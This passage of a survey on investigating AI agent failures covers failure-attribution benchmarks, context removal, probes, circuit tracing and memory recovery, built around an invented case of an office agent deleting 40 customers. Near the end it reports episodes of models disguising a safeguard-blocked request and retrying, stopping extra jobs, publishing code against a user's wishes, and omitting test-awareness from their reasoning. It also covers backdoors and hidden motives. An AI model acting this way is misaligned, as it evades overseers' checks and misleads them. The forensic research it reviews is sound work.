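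In a preliminary test on three systems, EAGER's F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 for detecting failures and from 0.63 to 0.79 for diagnosing them. Detection took about five seconds. EAGER could be useful to a company whose agents keep making the same mistakes, but a library of past failures would not help much with the first deletion of its kind.

### The decisive error

When there are no similar runs, the investigator needs failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a set of test problems with known answers). It contains expert-annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 of the benchmark's 184 runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles teams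 of agents automatically, and 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people designed.

The correct answer for each run is the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If *F*(τ) is 1 when run τ fails and 0 when it succeeds, the decisive error is at step

*d* = min { *t* : *F*(τ) = 1 and *F*(τ with step *t* corrected) = 0 }.

The correction applies only to step *t*, and the agent then continues from the changed situation. A later mistake caused by the one at step *t* should therefore disappear without its own correction.

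This is a causal definition, but many researchers apply it without making the correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that several methods ask a language model to read the finished log and judge what would have happened. It argues that such a label cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In one earlier study it cites, verification failures were frequent even in successful runs.

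### The decisive error in the office case

In the office case, the step selected depends on what "correction" means. The table gives three possible rules and the step each would select, assuming the correction would have prevented the deletion.

| What the investigator may correct | Decisive error | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Any false information the agent received | e2, the old note | Fix the note and check what agents write to memory |
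| The agent's conclusions, but not the information it received | e5, the written reasoning | Make the agent resolve conflicts between sources |
| Only plans and tool calls | e6, the plan | Check every delete condition before it runs |

An investigator could choose e2 because the false definition entered the run there. But the agent read the note accurately, so the read was not a mistake in the usual sense. The agent made the mistake in run 288, when it wrote the note, and Who&When's definition covers only the steps of the failed run. An investigator who followed that definition strictly might reject e2 and never open the log of run 288.

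At e5 the agent had both the note and the schema file and drew the wrong conclusion, so e5 seems the most natural choice if the aim is to judge the agent's conduct. But if the model would have planned the same deletion without the sentence at e5, correcting e5 would change nothing and e6 would be the decisive error. The delete call, e8, would also pass the test, but it comes later.

The investigator also has to decide how good the corrected step is allowed to be. At e4, the agent could have run a query that compared customers' names and addresses, which might have found the real duplicates and prevented everything that followed. With enough hindsight, almost any step could be called the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. This rules out corrections that depend on information the agent didn't have, but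 the better query was feasible, and so was asking the user. Whether it was a mistake to do neither depends on the standard the investigator applies.

How success is defined also matters. If the agent had stopped at e5 to ask what "archived" meant, the 40 customers would have been safe, but the duplicates would still have been in the database. The company would surely prefer that outcome, but a benchmark that scores completed tasks might count it as a failure.

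The definition of the decisive error also works poorly when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose a second file had repeated the note's false definition. Correcting only one of the two sources might not have prevented the deletion, in which case neither would count as the decisive error, even though the agent relied on both. The decisive error would instead be e5 or e6, and an investigator who corrected only that step would leave two false files in place.

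### How often experts agree

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts examined 289 failed runs and marked every step they judged to have contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one. Some disagreements reflected different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame a different step from an analyst who also accepted writing code first.

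*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Three annotators looked for the critical error in 400 runs of conversational agents and 86 runs of programming agents. Their agreement on the step, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 for the conversational runs and 0.67 for the programming runs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The annotators had different tasks, which helps reconcile the two results. Two experts who mark every faulty step can disagree about several minor mistakes and still agree about the worst one. The 16.2% therefore probably overstates disagreement about the decisive error. The lower kappa for programming agents also makes sense, since their runs averaged about 120 steps, compared with 29 for the conversational agents.

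Expert annotation is slow. Experts in a study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to annotate each run by a hand-designed team of agents, and these runs averaged only 33 steps. This is practical after a serious incident, but not for thousands of ordinary failures.

### Asking a language model to find the error

Who&When came with three ways to automate the search. In the simplest, a language model reads the whole log at once and names the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step method, the model reads one step at a time and stops when it judges that the decisive error has occurred. In binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step is left.

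Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the whole log at once may lose track of details or miscount the steps. A model that reads one step at a time cannot use later evidence. In the office case, nothing at e2 shows that the note is false, because the schema file appears only at e3. Binary search needs only about seven decisions for a log of 128 steps, but one wrong decision near the start permanently excludes the step where the run went wrong.

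The best original results on Who&When were 53.5% accuracy at identifying the agent and 14.2% at identifying the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The agent should be easier to identify, since a run usually has far fewer agents than steps. The office case has only one agent, so naming it would always be correct but would not help the investigator.

Deng and colleagues reran the three methods with newer language models and compared them with DeFA, which uses graphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one of these models, GLM-5.2.

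| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |

Newer models have clearly helped, particularly with binary search, which reached 37.5% accuracy for the exact step with Qwen3.8-Max. But reading the whole log at once reached only 17.9%, little better than the original 14.2%. That rises to 46.7% if an answer one step away also counts, so the model's answer is often close to the correct step. The model may miscount, or choose between neighbouring steps differently from the annotators. In the office case, an answer of e6 would be wrong on the strict measure if the official label was e5, but an investigator who read the steps around e6 would quickly find e5.

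DeFA was the most accurate of the eight methods compared at identifying both the responsible agent and the exact step where the run went wrong. When answers within three steps of the correct one also counted, it was only 3.2 points better than reading the whole log at once, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 3.8 points worse. An investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from the more elaborate method. The three-step tolerance is more generous in short runs, though, because it allows a window of seven steps, which covers most of a ten-step log.

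All the methods performed poorly on long runs, which are the ones investigators most need help with. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

Missing information in the logs may limit how reliably the faulty step can be found. Who&When records what each agent produced at each step, but not the context it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces another benchmark, TraceElephant, which includes that context for every step. Without that context, an investigator in the office case could not choose between e2 and e5.

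### What graphs add

DeFA starts by connecting steps that belong together by convention, such as a tool call and its result. A language model writes rules for recognising these pairs, and ordinary code applies them. The model then adds edges wherever a later step uses earlier content. It divides a long log into segments and reads each in full alongside summaries of the others. It picks out suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and which later steps adopted or corrected them. This gives a second, smaller graph of how the failure may have spread. Finally, the model compares the steps in this graph and chooses the one where it judges the run went wrong.

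In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table. At step 16, another agent left *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the domestic ranking, out of its comparison and included the film just below it. The answer at step 19 was therefore five films instead of six. DeFA connected the three steps, and comparing step 16 with the table showed that the table was right and the agent had misread it. DeFA identified step 16 as the error, which matched the experts' label.

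When Deng and colleagues removed both graphs, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 52.7% to 36.4%. When they kept the same candidate steps but removed the second graph's edges and their explanations, it fell to 40.2%. These large drops suggest that tracing an error through the run helps the model choose among suspicious steps.

The tests do not show whether the edges have to be correct. Each edge in the second graph comes with a written explanation, and writing these explanations may help the model even when some of the edges are wrong. Deng and colleagues could have checked this by giving the model false edges, as Zhao did with counterfeit graphs, but none of their five tests did. They acknowledge that missing or wrong edges can affect the result, especially in long runs.

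According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an earlier causal inference method that Ma and colleagues published in 2025 identified the step where a run went wrong with 36.2% accuracy, compared with less than 15% for previous methods. The fixes it suggested improved task success by an average of 22.4%. This improvement is more useful evidence than agreement with annotators, because it comes from trying the fixes.

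Researchers who call such graphs causal usually mean that a model inferred the causes from the log. The edge from step 12 to step 16 in the film example is therefore an inferred data-flow edge, not a causal one.

### Benchmarks with planted errors

Human labels are expensive and sometimes disputed, so several teams create failures with a known cause. *AgenTracer* (2025) introduces faults into successful runs and corrects steps in failed runs, which produced more than 2,000 labelled errors. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, planted an error at one step and let the agent continue. They kept the run only if it then failed. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the resulting 12,326 runs come from 15 agent frameworks and that each is labelled with the agent, the step and one of 18 error types.

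Scores on this benchmark are much higher. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time. Even the method of reading the whole log at once scored 69.7%, nearly four times its score on Who&When. Part of the difference may come from clearer labels, since the planted error is known to have turned success into failure. But planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones.

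*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found strong evidence that some planted errors can be located from superficial cues. It examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games, from Who&When Pro. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation found the planted error in every run. The agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error in almost every run, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the logs, was right 58.8% of the time.

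Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to rely on this accident. Their accuracy was at least 99.7%, but it fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. DeFA doesn't train on the labels either, so its 80.3% probably doesn't come from the same shortcut, but Xu and Gao did not test it.

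The AFTraj benchmark mixes planted and natural failures. A classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall because two-thirds of the test cases were planted. With a different mix, one of them would have scored clearly higher. A company investigating its own agents' mistakes should therefore pay most attention to the scores on natural failures.

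The scoring rule can also hide differences between methods. In Aegis, where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation, blaming every agent scored an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent was correct in 1.5% of runs and GPT-4.1 was correct in 20.7%.

Identifying the type of error is harder than finding the step. On the Who&When Pro runs for which DeFA found 80.3% of the steps, it chose the right type of error only 41.0% of the time, and reading the whole log at once gave the right type 28.0% of the time. TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, also covers error types, with a classification of errors and a collection of runs that people annotated using it. Deng and colleagues did not include TRAIL in their tests.

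### Asking for several candidates

Since the decisive error can depend on the investigator's standards, a list of candidates may be more useful than a single answer. In and colleagues asked language models to examine each run three times and ranked the steps by how often the models named them. They scored this ranking against the experts' votes, with 1 for a perfect order. On runs by the human-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, while a random ranking scored 0.13. Combining one answer each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss-120B raised the score to 0.50.

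In and colleagues attribute the poor results on Who&When to its demand for a single correct step, not to weak models. Their evidence does not fully support this, because their score gives partial credit and so cannot be compared directly with exact-step accuracy. A score of 0.50 also leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Their advice to combine different models is still sound, because different models disagreed with one another more than repeated answers from the same model did.

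Other researchers aim for a range of steps likely to contain the error. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions conformal attribution, which gives such ranges with calibrated error rates. For the office agent, a range from e2 to e6 would cover all three candidates and leave out the backup check and the deletion. The investigator could then correct the note, the reasoning and the plan one at a time and rerun the agent after each change.

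## Explaining the neural network's part in a decision

After tracing the office agent's mistake to the plan (e6) and the delete call that followed (e8), the investigator still has to explain why the model acted on the old note and not on the schema file.

The network's activations, the internal numbers it computed while producing the delete call, are almost certainly no longer in the accelerator's memory. But anyone with the weights and the exact tokens of the context window can recompute the activations by running those tokens through the network, with small rounding differences between chips.

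Recomputing the activations is also more practical than storing them. The office agent's context window holds about 110 KB of text, or perhaps 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with public weights, has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, one copy of these activations would take 39 gigabytes, while the log of the whole run takes 130 KB. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) suggested recording a model's internal values for investigators. For a large language model, it makes more sense to save the exact input and the weights.

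| Method | What it measures | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How strongly each part of the input affects an output | Exact input and weights |
| Context removal | How much less likely an action becomes without a passage | Exact input, sampling settings, and a way to get the model's probabilities for a chosen text |
| Probes | Whether the activations contain a particular piece of information | Exact input, weights and labelled examples |
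| Circuit tracing | Which internal patterns led to one output token | Exact input, weights and a second network trained to make the activations readable |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | Complete transcript, without summaries |

The office company has grey-box access, so it would need the provider's help with most of these methods.

### Feature attribution

Many feature-attribution methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. It can be misleading on its own, because an input may have pushed the output to its maximum, where further small changes make no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with a method called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline, to the actual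 input. The score of input *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα,

where *F* is the output, *x* is the actual input, *x*′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

Suppose a robot computes a braking score from the closeness of an obstacle, *x*₁, and its own speed, *x*₂, using *F* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁. With a closeness of 2 and a speed of 3, the score is 8. If the baseline is a stationary robot with no obstacle nearby, both inputs start at 0:

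- Closeness scores 2 × ∫₀¹ (3α + 1) dα = 2 × 2.5 = 5.
- Speed scores 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3.

If the baseline is instead a robot moving at the same speed with no obstacle nearby, closeness scores 8 and speed scores 0. Both results are correct but compare the braking with different situations, so an investigator should state the baseline with the scores. Choosing a baseline is harder with text, because a common choice, a string of blank or zero inputs, is unlike anything the model normally receives.

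In both cases the scores add up to 8, the difference in output between the actual input and the baseline. The formula guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the scores explain the decision. A better test is to remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and check whether the output changes more than when random parts are removed. In another test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which should completely change any explanation of what the network had learned. Explanations from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same when the upper layers were random.

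Another weakness of gradients is that, in agents' transcripts, they can give high scores to punctuation and formatting that affect an action but have little to do with the investigator's question (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*).

### Images and scenes in a robot's log

For a camera image, feature attribution produces a saliency map, a picture of which regions most affected an output. Suppose the kitchen robot opens its gripper too early and drops the carrot. The log has a perception event with the image and an action event with the command to open. The saliency map shows which parts of the image most affected the command, so the investigator should attach it to both events, along with the policy's version, the attribution method and the baseline. The entry should also state when the investigator made the map, so nobody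 mistakes it for something the robot recorded. If the brightest region is a reflection on the pot's lid, the investigator can blur the reflection and check whether the policy still favours opening the gripper.

A scene graph describes the objects in an image and how they relate. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021) uses scene graphs to explain why a robot could not pick something up. A neural network turns the robot's camera image into statements such as "credit card, underneath, newspaper". The software selects the statements about the object the robot could not pick up, ranks them by how well they explain the failure, and puts the highest-ranked ones into a sentence.

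The network predicted relations with 84.9% accuracy, but the test was fairly easy. All the images came from a simulator, and the network received the correct outline and name of every object. On a real robot, it would also have to find and identify the objects.

The scene graph comes from a separate network, so it can explain the failed pick but doesn't show what the robot's policy detected. If the graph includes the newspaper and the robot reached straight through the newspaper for the card, the policy may have missed the newspaper, or detected it and still chosen a bad movement. A saliency map of the policy could help show which happened.

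### Explanations stored in vehicles

*Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that self-driving cars store an explanation with each action for accident investigators. In its example, a self-driving car and a human-driven car crash when both turn left at the same moment at a four-way intersection without traffic lights, and there may be no witnesses. The self-driving car's record would contain its action, a justification for it and an estimate of the remaining risk. The explanation could be a sentence, saying for example that the car changed its route because of a traffic jam, or a picture of what the car detected.

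An explanation recorded at the time could not have been adapted after the crash to suit the manufacturer, but it can still be wrong. If the car's cameras missed the other vehicle, the stored reason might be that the road was clear. This would help investigators find the perception error, provided the car also stored the images. If a separate network writes the explanations, it may also produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the steering.

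The choice of explanation method also matters. Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods Atakishiyev and colleagues list for explaining image networks, did badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Atakishiyev and colleagues also call for driving systems that are understandable by design, as explanations added afterwards may not be enough. Their intersection case is an illustration, and they did not test whether investigators reached better conclusions. Manufacturers that store explanations should also keep the images and the exact version of the network, so investigators can check the explanations with another method.

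### Removing parts of the context

For a language model, an investigator can remove a passage from the input and measure how much less likely the recorded action becomes. The model assigns a probability to each token of the action, given the context and the tokens before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole action, which is 0 for a certain action and increasingly negative for less likely ones. The contribution of a passage *s* to an action *a* is

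*C*(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | context) − log *p*(*a* | context without *s*).

The table gives invented values for the office agent's delete call.

| Text given to the model | Log-probability of the delete call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| e1 to e4 | −0.4 | 67% |
| e1 to e4, without the note (e2) | −3.1 | 5% |
| e1 to e4, without the schema file (e3) | −0.2 | 82% |
| e1 to e7 | −0.1 | 90% |
| e1 to e7, without the note (e2) | −0.2 | 82% |

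With only the first four events, the note contributes −0.4 − (−3.1) = 2.7, which makes the delete call about 15 times as likely. The schema file contributes −0.2, which makes the call slightly less likely. If the investigator used the right model and the exact text, the first result supports a causal edge from the note to the delete call, in the limited sense that removing the note changed the probability of the call. To find out how the rest of the run would have gone, the investigator would need to rerun the agent repeatedly.

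When all seven earlier events are present, the note contributes only 0.1, because the written reasoning and the plan by then contain the same false definition. An investigator who deleted only the note from the final context window would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, deal with the order of events by revealing the transcript to the model one piece at a time. The gain from each piece is the resulting change in the action's log-probability. They then score each sentence in the pieces with the largest gains by how far the log-probability falls without the sentence, and by how close the sentence alone comes to producing the same log-probability as the whole text.

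The researchers tried this on eight runs of agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. The run contained no error message or failed tool call, so a search for technical faults would have found nothing. However, they designed the eight cases, and natural incidents may have less obvious causes.

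In the office case, the note's score also could not show how the model weighed the note against the schema file. The method scores a sentence using only the text up to the end of the piece that contains it, and the note comes before the schema file.

Removing one passage at a time also misses the combined effects of several passages. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of passages and fits a simple linear model that predicts the effect of each removal. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, even with only 32 removals.

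Two tests are common for methods of this kind. The first removes the *k* highest-scoring passages and measures how far the response's log-probability falls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) averages this fall over the response's tokens. The second test checks whether the scores predict the effects of other removals. Both tests depend on removing text, as the methods do, so they can miss the same problems.

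That blind spot occurs when the model already knows what a passage says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of software documentation saying that a command works in an older version of a program. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage changes little, so the passage's score is close to zero.

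They compared how four methods ranked the same passages before and after further training had put the relevant knowledge into the model's weights. A passage that supports the answer should keep its rank. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

The schema file's small effect is therefore hard to interpret. The office agent's model had probably already learned that "archived" often means inactive, and removing the file would not remove that knowledge. The investigator could replace the file with one that gives "archived" an unusual meaning, such as "awaiting payment", and see whether the model's output changes.

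### When the agent's model is unavailable

A company without access to the model's weights or probabilities can analyse the transcript with another model. Liu and colleagues used small open models to study actions by GPT-4.1, whose weights are secret. Their method begins with a specific question about an action, such as where the condition "status=archived" came from.

To trace the condition, the software would describe an alternative action that does not commit to it. It would then have the small model choose between the real action and the alternative, and use gradients to find which parts of the transcript most affect the choice. Finally, it would raise the scores of words related to the question.

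The researchers tested this method on 1,041 questions. With one small model, Granite 3.3-2B, it ranked the correct source first 57% of the time, compared with 32% for removing one passage at a time, and took 2.8 seconds per question instead of 12.9. With another, Qwen3.5-2B, removing passages ranked the correct source first more often, 45% of the time compared with 38% for the method. A combination of three small models, with a language model to settle disagreements, found the source 64.5% of the time.

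These scores measure agreement with labels based on the visible transcript. Liu and colleagues say they trace the recorded basis of an action and do not claim to have found what caused it inside GPT-4.1. The same limit applies to *LMLineage* (2026), which matches each sentence an agent produces to supporting passages without using the agent's weights.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular piece of information in a network's activations. In the office case, it could help establish whether the model registered the conflict between the note and the schema file. The provider would write several hundred examples in which two sources conflict and several hundred in which they agree. It would run them through the model, save the activations *h* just before the plan, and train a probe such as

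*p*(conflict) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are values learned from the examples and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. It would then apply the probe to the activations from the office run.

The probe should first succeed on new examples with different wording, since it might only have learned to recognise words such as "however". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a further check, which is to train the same type of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels may reflect its ability to memorise more than the information in the activations.

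Even a good probe can find information that the network did not use. A high score for conflict in the office run would show that the activations distinguished conflicting sources from consistent ones, but the conflict might not have affected the plan. The provider could test this by moving the activations further in the direction *w*, a technique called steering, and checking whether the model became more likely to question the user.

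A probe can only test for something an investigator has already thought to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more open-ended method that translates activations into text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one part of the method turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A close reconstruction suggests that the description preserved much of the activation's information.

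But the description may also contain an invented detail that barely worsens the reconstruction. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its Mythos Preview model, warns of such details and treats a concept as well supported only if it recurs at several positions in the text.

In one test, AI agents investigated a model with a deliberately hidden bad motive. Agents with this tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents using other methods, according to Noqta (2026). Even with the tool, the agents missed the motive in most attempts.

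### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows a computation through the network's layers. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each can contribute to many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of "features". These features are internal patterns, such as one that becomes active in text about Texas, whereas the features in feature attribution are parts of the input. The software then estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and finally to one output token.

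Anthropic calls the result an attribution graph. "Circuit graph" is a safer name in an investigation, because it differs in scope from a graph of events. A circuit graph's nodes are internal features at particular positions in the text, and its edges are estimated contributions within a single pass through the network. In the office run, it would cover only computation within one model call. An investigator could make one for the word "archived" in the delete condition, but it could not show that run 288 wrote the false note.

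*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces several computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the circuit graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". This kind of intervention is the best test of a circuit graph, because the graph is built from an approximation of the network.

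The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also does not explain the behaviour of attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions. This matters in the office case because a circuit graph might show that information from the note reached the plan, without explaining why the network drew on the note more than on the schema file. A context window of 30,000 tokens would also make the graph much harder to read.

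### Written reasoning as evidence

Most investigators can read the agent's written reasoning without any of these methods, and some tools rely heavily on it. *TRACE* (2026), which diagnoses agents' mistakes, treats this reasoning as the key signal because agents often name the document they are following. The office agent's reasoning mentions neither the note nor the schema file, so this approach would have little evidence to use.

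A model's written reasoning can also leave out influences that changed its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

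A model's account can also be wrong about how it reached a correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The circuit graph had one path that estimated the approximate sum and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

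Ezell and colleagues reported that training pressure on written reasoning can lead models to hide their behaviour. Developers can apply this pressure by accident if the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, also has access to the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error makes these models' written reasoning weaker evidence, though it does not prove that they hide their reasons.

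Methods that examine a model's internals have found some of what its written reasoning omits. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 before its release, the translated activations showed signs that the model was treating tasks as tests without writing this in its reasoning. Noqta reports rates of about 16% for tasks involving destructive code, 26% for a programming benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. The Decoder's headline, which describes models as "faking" their reasoning, goes further than this evidence, because omitting something is different from inventing a false account.

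An investigator can also test whether the reasoning had any effect on the decision. In the invented figures for the office agent, the delete call had a probability of 67% before the model wrote its reasoning and plan, and 90% once the reasoning, plan and backup check were in the context window. The model was already likely to delete the archived rows before it wrote down a reason.

### What developers have found in particular episodes

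Developers have begun to investigate real misbehaviour by examining models' internals. Anthropic tried circuit graphs, sparse autoencoder features and related tools in its assessment of Opus 4.6, and published more detailed findings for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

Some of the episodes involved early versions of Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, one version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, also shut down others. Another published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. In an episode from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, a safeguard blocked the model from starting a program with elevated permissions. The model wrote that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Another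 safeguard stopped the second attempt.

The transcript in this last case already contains the acknowledgement and the disguised second attempt. Anthropic's researchers also examined the activations and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning in these episodes. They concluded that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its text did not make this clear.

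The features make an innocent technical misunderstanding less likely, but "aware" is a strong conclusion. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, and a concealment feature could also activate when a model reads about concealment or considers whether a command might look like concealment. *White-Box Interpretability* describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature responded to terms such as "dishonest", so it may reflect the subject of the text and is no evidence that the model felt guilty.

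Steering gives better evidence of cause. According to the same summary, Anthropic found that steering with features or directions associated with positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Reading a transcript could not have established this, because the researchers had to change the activations and observe the result. However, the finding describes a tendency across many situations and would not show that such a pattern caused a particular deletion.

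Internal methods can also help investigators choose which transcripts to read. *Section 4b*, from the same series of summaries, describes software that sampled transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and flagged those in which features for deception, distress and similar concepts were unusually active. The software then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour. This method could find an episode whose text looks harmless, but it would miss misbehaviour for which nobody had identified a feature.

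In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic identified "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. This description covers two errors that Ezell and colleagues distinguish, one of observation and one of understanding. A probe that tests whether the model's activations represent the evidence could help tell them apart. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat findings from a model's internals as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause.

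### Restoring a model from memory

All the internal methods need the version of the network that made the decision. Some networks in cars and other devices keep learning after release, so the manufacturer's original copy may differ from the one involved in an accident. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, AiP, that restores such a network from copies of the device's main memory and GPU memory.

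AiP first finds the program object that represents the whole model. It follows the object's links to each layer and searches for blocks of numbers with the right shape and size, discarding damaged or outdated ones. The GPU's memory holds many weights as long rows of numbers with no markers between layers, so AiP uses information from main memory to work out where each layer begins. It then loads the weights into an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer.

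The researchers restored all 30 models, the largest with about 95 million weights. Each restored model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between about one minute and six hours.

They also simulated an investigation of a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. An attacker had added altered images to the car's continuing training, creating a backdoor that could make the network misread a sign with a small mark on it. A method that used only the network's inputs and outputs failed to detect the backdoor after more than 40 hours in each test. A method that examined the restored network took about an hour and a half and identified the affected type of sign every time, though in four cases it also flagged an unaffected type.

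Finding a backdoor does not show that it caused the crash. In some of the simulated networks, the mark triggered the backdoor on fewer than 10% of the images. To check whether the restored network misreads the sign, the investigator would need a photograph of it at the scene or, preferably, the car's own camera image.

AiP recovers the numbers in a network but not any custom code its developers wrote to run it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents ZEN, a tool that also recovers this code from memory. ZEN then compares the recovered model with a library of well-known ones and modifies the closest match until it works like the recovered model. In the paper's drone example, ZEN found 59,054 functions in memory, narrowed them to the 342 that belonged to the network, and identified the network as a modified version of YOLOv5, a public object-detection model.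 ZEN identified the right starting model for all 21 models, including Llama 3.

ZEN needs an intact copy of the device's memory and does not work if the hardware encrypts that memory. It is also designed for models that run on common software such as PyTorch. It may suit a recovered drone or an agent on a company's own computer, but it would not help the office company, whose model ran on the provider's machines.

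## Testing a suspected cause by running the agent again

The office company now has a plausible hypothesis that the agent deleted 40 customers because it had read the false note (e2). A graph edge or a high feature-attribution score can suggest this, but neither shows what the agent would have done without the note. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any such claim needs an experiment. The investigator restores the state from before the suspected cause, changes only that cause, lets the agent continue, and compares the results.

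Context removal tests a suspected cause of a single output. When the agent runs again, it can also write different reasoning, make a different plan and call different tools.

### Replay and rerun

A replay steps through the run again using the recorded model outputs and tool results. In a rerun, the model generates new outputs from a recorded starting point, so the result may differ. A replay of the office run could show whether the harness passed the delete command to the database correctly. Only a rerun can show how the agent behaves without the note, because the note was in the model's input when it produced the recorded outputs.

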